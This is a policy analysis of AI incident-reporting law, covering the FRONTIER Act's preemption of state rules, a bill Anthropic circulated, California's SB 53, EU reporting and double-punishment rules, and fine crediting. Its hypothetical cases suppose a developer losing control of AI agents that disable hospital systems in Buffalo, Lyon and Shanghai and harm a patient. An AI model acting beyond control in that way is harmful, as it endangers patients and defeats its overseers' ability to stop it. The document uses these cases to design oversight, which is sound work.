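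States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and their control over what state agencies buy. California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, because consumer protection and nuisance law are not specific to AI developers.

The FRONTIER Act would widen the definition of a reportable incident and let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and sue for the federal penalty. If most states opted in, the reporting duty would have far more enforcers than it has now. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a similar arrangement for the bill's verification rules.

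Several details weaken that protection:

- The ban on state rules is wider than the federal duty. It covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", for example. If a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons failed for a week without causing harm, federal law might not require a report, and no state could require one either.
- The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a reporting channel but sets no later date for preemption to begin. On a plain reading, for up to six months developers might have nowhere to send a federal report and no state duty to file one.
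- State attorneys general opt in under regulations that a Commerce Department official "may" write. An official who delayed them could keep the states out.
- While a federal suit is under way, states cannot sue over the same violations, and the bill pauses any suits they have already filed. The pause ends if the federal case closes without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient settlement that counted as such a decision could therefore end a stronger state case.

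Only the Commerce Secretary could halt a model over an imminent catastrophe. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. This would prevent conflicting federal orders, but a captured or hesitant Secretary could block the strongest sanction.

The bill also has no clause that ends preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties. If a court ruled that compulsory reports violated developers' freedom of speech, the ban on state reporting rules might survive, leaving developers with no duty to report.

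#### Objections and status

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of any route for whistleblowers. The sponsors' earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

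The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported that month in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The updated text may fix some of the weaknesses above.

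Three other members of Congress published an outline for a competing bipartisan bill on the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could produce a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

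### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, partly because it would not require evaluators to have a licence. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it by early December.

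The two proposals differ most in who can stop a model. Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the order later. Going to court first protects developers better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it may be too slow for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in two and a half days.

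### California's way of accepting a federal report

SB 53 avoids duplicate reports while keeping a role for the state. Its federal equivalence clause lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule that California has approved instead of filing separately with the state.

Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks California law, so the state's Attorney General can still seek a penalty if federal officials do nothing. The Office of Emergency Services must withdraw its approval of the federal rule if that rule becomes too weak. Under preemption, by contrast, a weakened federal rule would still displace the state's.

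If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty without its preemption section, California could probably accept it immediately, because it requires faster reporting than California's own rule and covers more incidents. Developers would file one report, and state prosecutors would remain as a backstop. But California might never see the report, so it would benefit from adopting New York's requirement for a copy.

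### One form, one lead investigator

A shared form is the simplest remedy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency would run. A company would file once, and the system would send the report to the right authorities under five sets of rules, including NIS2, DORA and the data protection law. The AI Act is not in this initial group, so a developer whose model caused a data breach could still have to report separately to the AI Office.

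By contrast, the American cyberattack reporting law, CIRCIA, will not require a company to report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. But the exception applies only if the two agencies have signed an agreement to share reports, so delays by officials can prolong duplicate reporting.

For AI, a common form could contain the few facts that every authority needs, followed by short sections for each jurisdiction. Developers should also be able to notify authorities directly, such as by telephone, because hackers or a technical fault could disable a shared portal during a serious incident.

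When enforcers wait for one another, the remedy is to name a lead investigator. In American transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation generally takes priority over other agencies' investigations, though those agencies may take part in the Board's. If the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, decides that someone may have caused the accident deliberately, the Board cedes priority to the FBI.

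A lead authority that has priority but no deadline can block all the others if it is captured or overworked. An AI scheme could give the lead 72 hours to open an investigation and 90 days to decide on a penalty, after which any other authority could take over. If one lead in ten missed the first deadline, the average delay across all cases would be only about seven hours, and no single authority could block a case indefinitely. Authorities should be free to issue emergency safety orders at any time, whoever leads.

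### Crediting fines and the EU rule against double punishment

Authorities can avoid excessive punishment by subtracting what a company has already paid elsewhere. In 2018 the Brazilian oil company Petrobras agreed to penalties of about $853 million over a bribery scheme. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission took 10% each and credited the remaining 80% to Brazil.

EU law goes further. Article 50 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the rule can apply to heavy administrative fines on companies. In the *bpost* case, Belgium's postal regulator fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that two sets of proceedings over the same facts can be lawful if they meet these conditions:

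- They pursue different legitimate aims.
- Clear rules make it predictable that both could apply.
- The authorities coordinate and act close together in time.
- The combined penalty is no heavier than the offence deserves.

A strict bar on second punishments can shield a company from a large fine if a smaller one becomes final first. Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 for cheating on emissions tests. Germany fined it €1 billion in 2018, and that decision became final while Volkswagen was still appealing the Italian one. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand if both cases concerned the same facts, because the two countries' authorities had not coordinated sufficiently. The larger fine survived because it had become final first.

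The difference is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose three authorities assess the same concealment at $20 million, $50 million and $100 million:

| Rule | What the developer pays in total |
|---|---|
| No coordination | $170 million |
| Each authority credits earlier fines | $100 million, in whatever order they act |
| Only the first fine counts | $20 million, $50 million or $100 million |

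If the first penalty barred all later ones, a developer would hurry to settle with the mildest authority. Crediting earlier fines against later ones removes that incentive, so it is the better model for AI. Article 99 of the EU AI Act already moves in this direction by requiring national authorities to take account of other fines for the same conduct. But EU law does not treat an American fine as a first punishment, so crediting fines between the EU and the United States would need an agreement.

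### Sharing reports across borders

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether an arrangement with the US government would cover a Californian state office. SB 53's list of bodies that may receive California's reports does not mention foreign regulators, and its phrase "appropriate state agencies" may not cover agencies in New York or Illinois. Until officials close these gaps, the quickest solution is for the developer to send all the authorities the same notice and give them written consent to discuss it with each other.

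Authorities also need to describe incidents in the same way. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Using the framework is voluntary, and it sets no thresholds or deadlines. Standard descriptions would still help officials in Brussels and Seoul notice when they have received reports of the same failure.

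Sharing incident information with a rival power serves a different purpose, which is to avoid retaliation for accidents. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Suppose an American company lost control of AI agents and they disabled a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a prompt message from US officials could keep them from retaliating. US officials would need to disclose only that the attack was unintended, whether it was continuing, and how to block it.

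A communication channel between governments doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. The federal government also can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about, and none of the three state laws requires the state to pass reports on to the federal government.

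### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a Californian developer finds strong evidence that it has lost control of some agents running on a model it sells in America and Europe. The agents have disabled software at a hospital in Buffalo, New York, where a patient has received a dangerous dose of a drug, and seriously disrupted a hospital network in Lyon. Some of the agents are still active.

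Under present rules, the developer has until Tuesday morning to warn an appropriate police or safety authority in each state. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, its report to the AI Office is due on Wednesday. It must report to New York's AI office by Thursday, but California's Office of Emergency Services may not receive its formal report until 16 March, even though the engineers and the logs are in California.

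With a shared form and a lead investigator, the same incident could run like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Engineers cut off the agents' access and save the logs |
| Hour 2 | The developer sends one short notice to the reporting offices and attorneys general of both states, the AI Office and emergency services in both places; it also warns the hospitals |
| Hour 4 | California's Attorney General becomes the lead, because the evidence is there; New York and the AI Office each name a contact |
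| Hour 6 | New York orders the developer to shut down the agents, and the AI Office asks it to preserve the model; it stops every running copy and keeps one offline |
| Hour 24 | The developer tells all the authorities whether any agents are still active |
| Hour 48 | It adds the details that the EU's Code requires |
| Hour 72 | If California has not opened an investigation, New York or the AI Office can take the lead |
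| Day 15 | The developer sends a fuller account to everyone |
| Day 90 | If California has not decided on a penalty, another authority can take over |

The notice at hour 2 would meet the first deadline everywhere, so the engineers could go back to the agents. If saving evidence would delay the shutdown, the safety order should come first, since an investigation can proceed without some of the logs.

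California's Attorney General would lead only the shared work, such as interviews and requests for records. The Commission and New York would keep their own legal powers, because neither can hand them to a California official. All three could question an engineer in one interview instead of three.

If a manager had hidden the incident for a month, both states might seek their $1 million maximum for a first violation, and the Commission might set its fine at $40 million. The developer would then owe $42 million without credits and $40 million with them. At the fines American states can now impose, double punishment is a much smaller problem than duplicate paperwork or incidents that no enforcer investigates.
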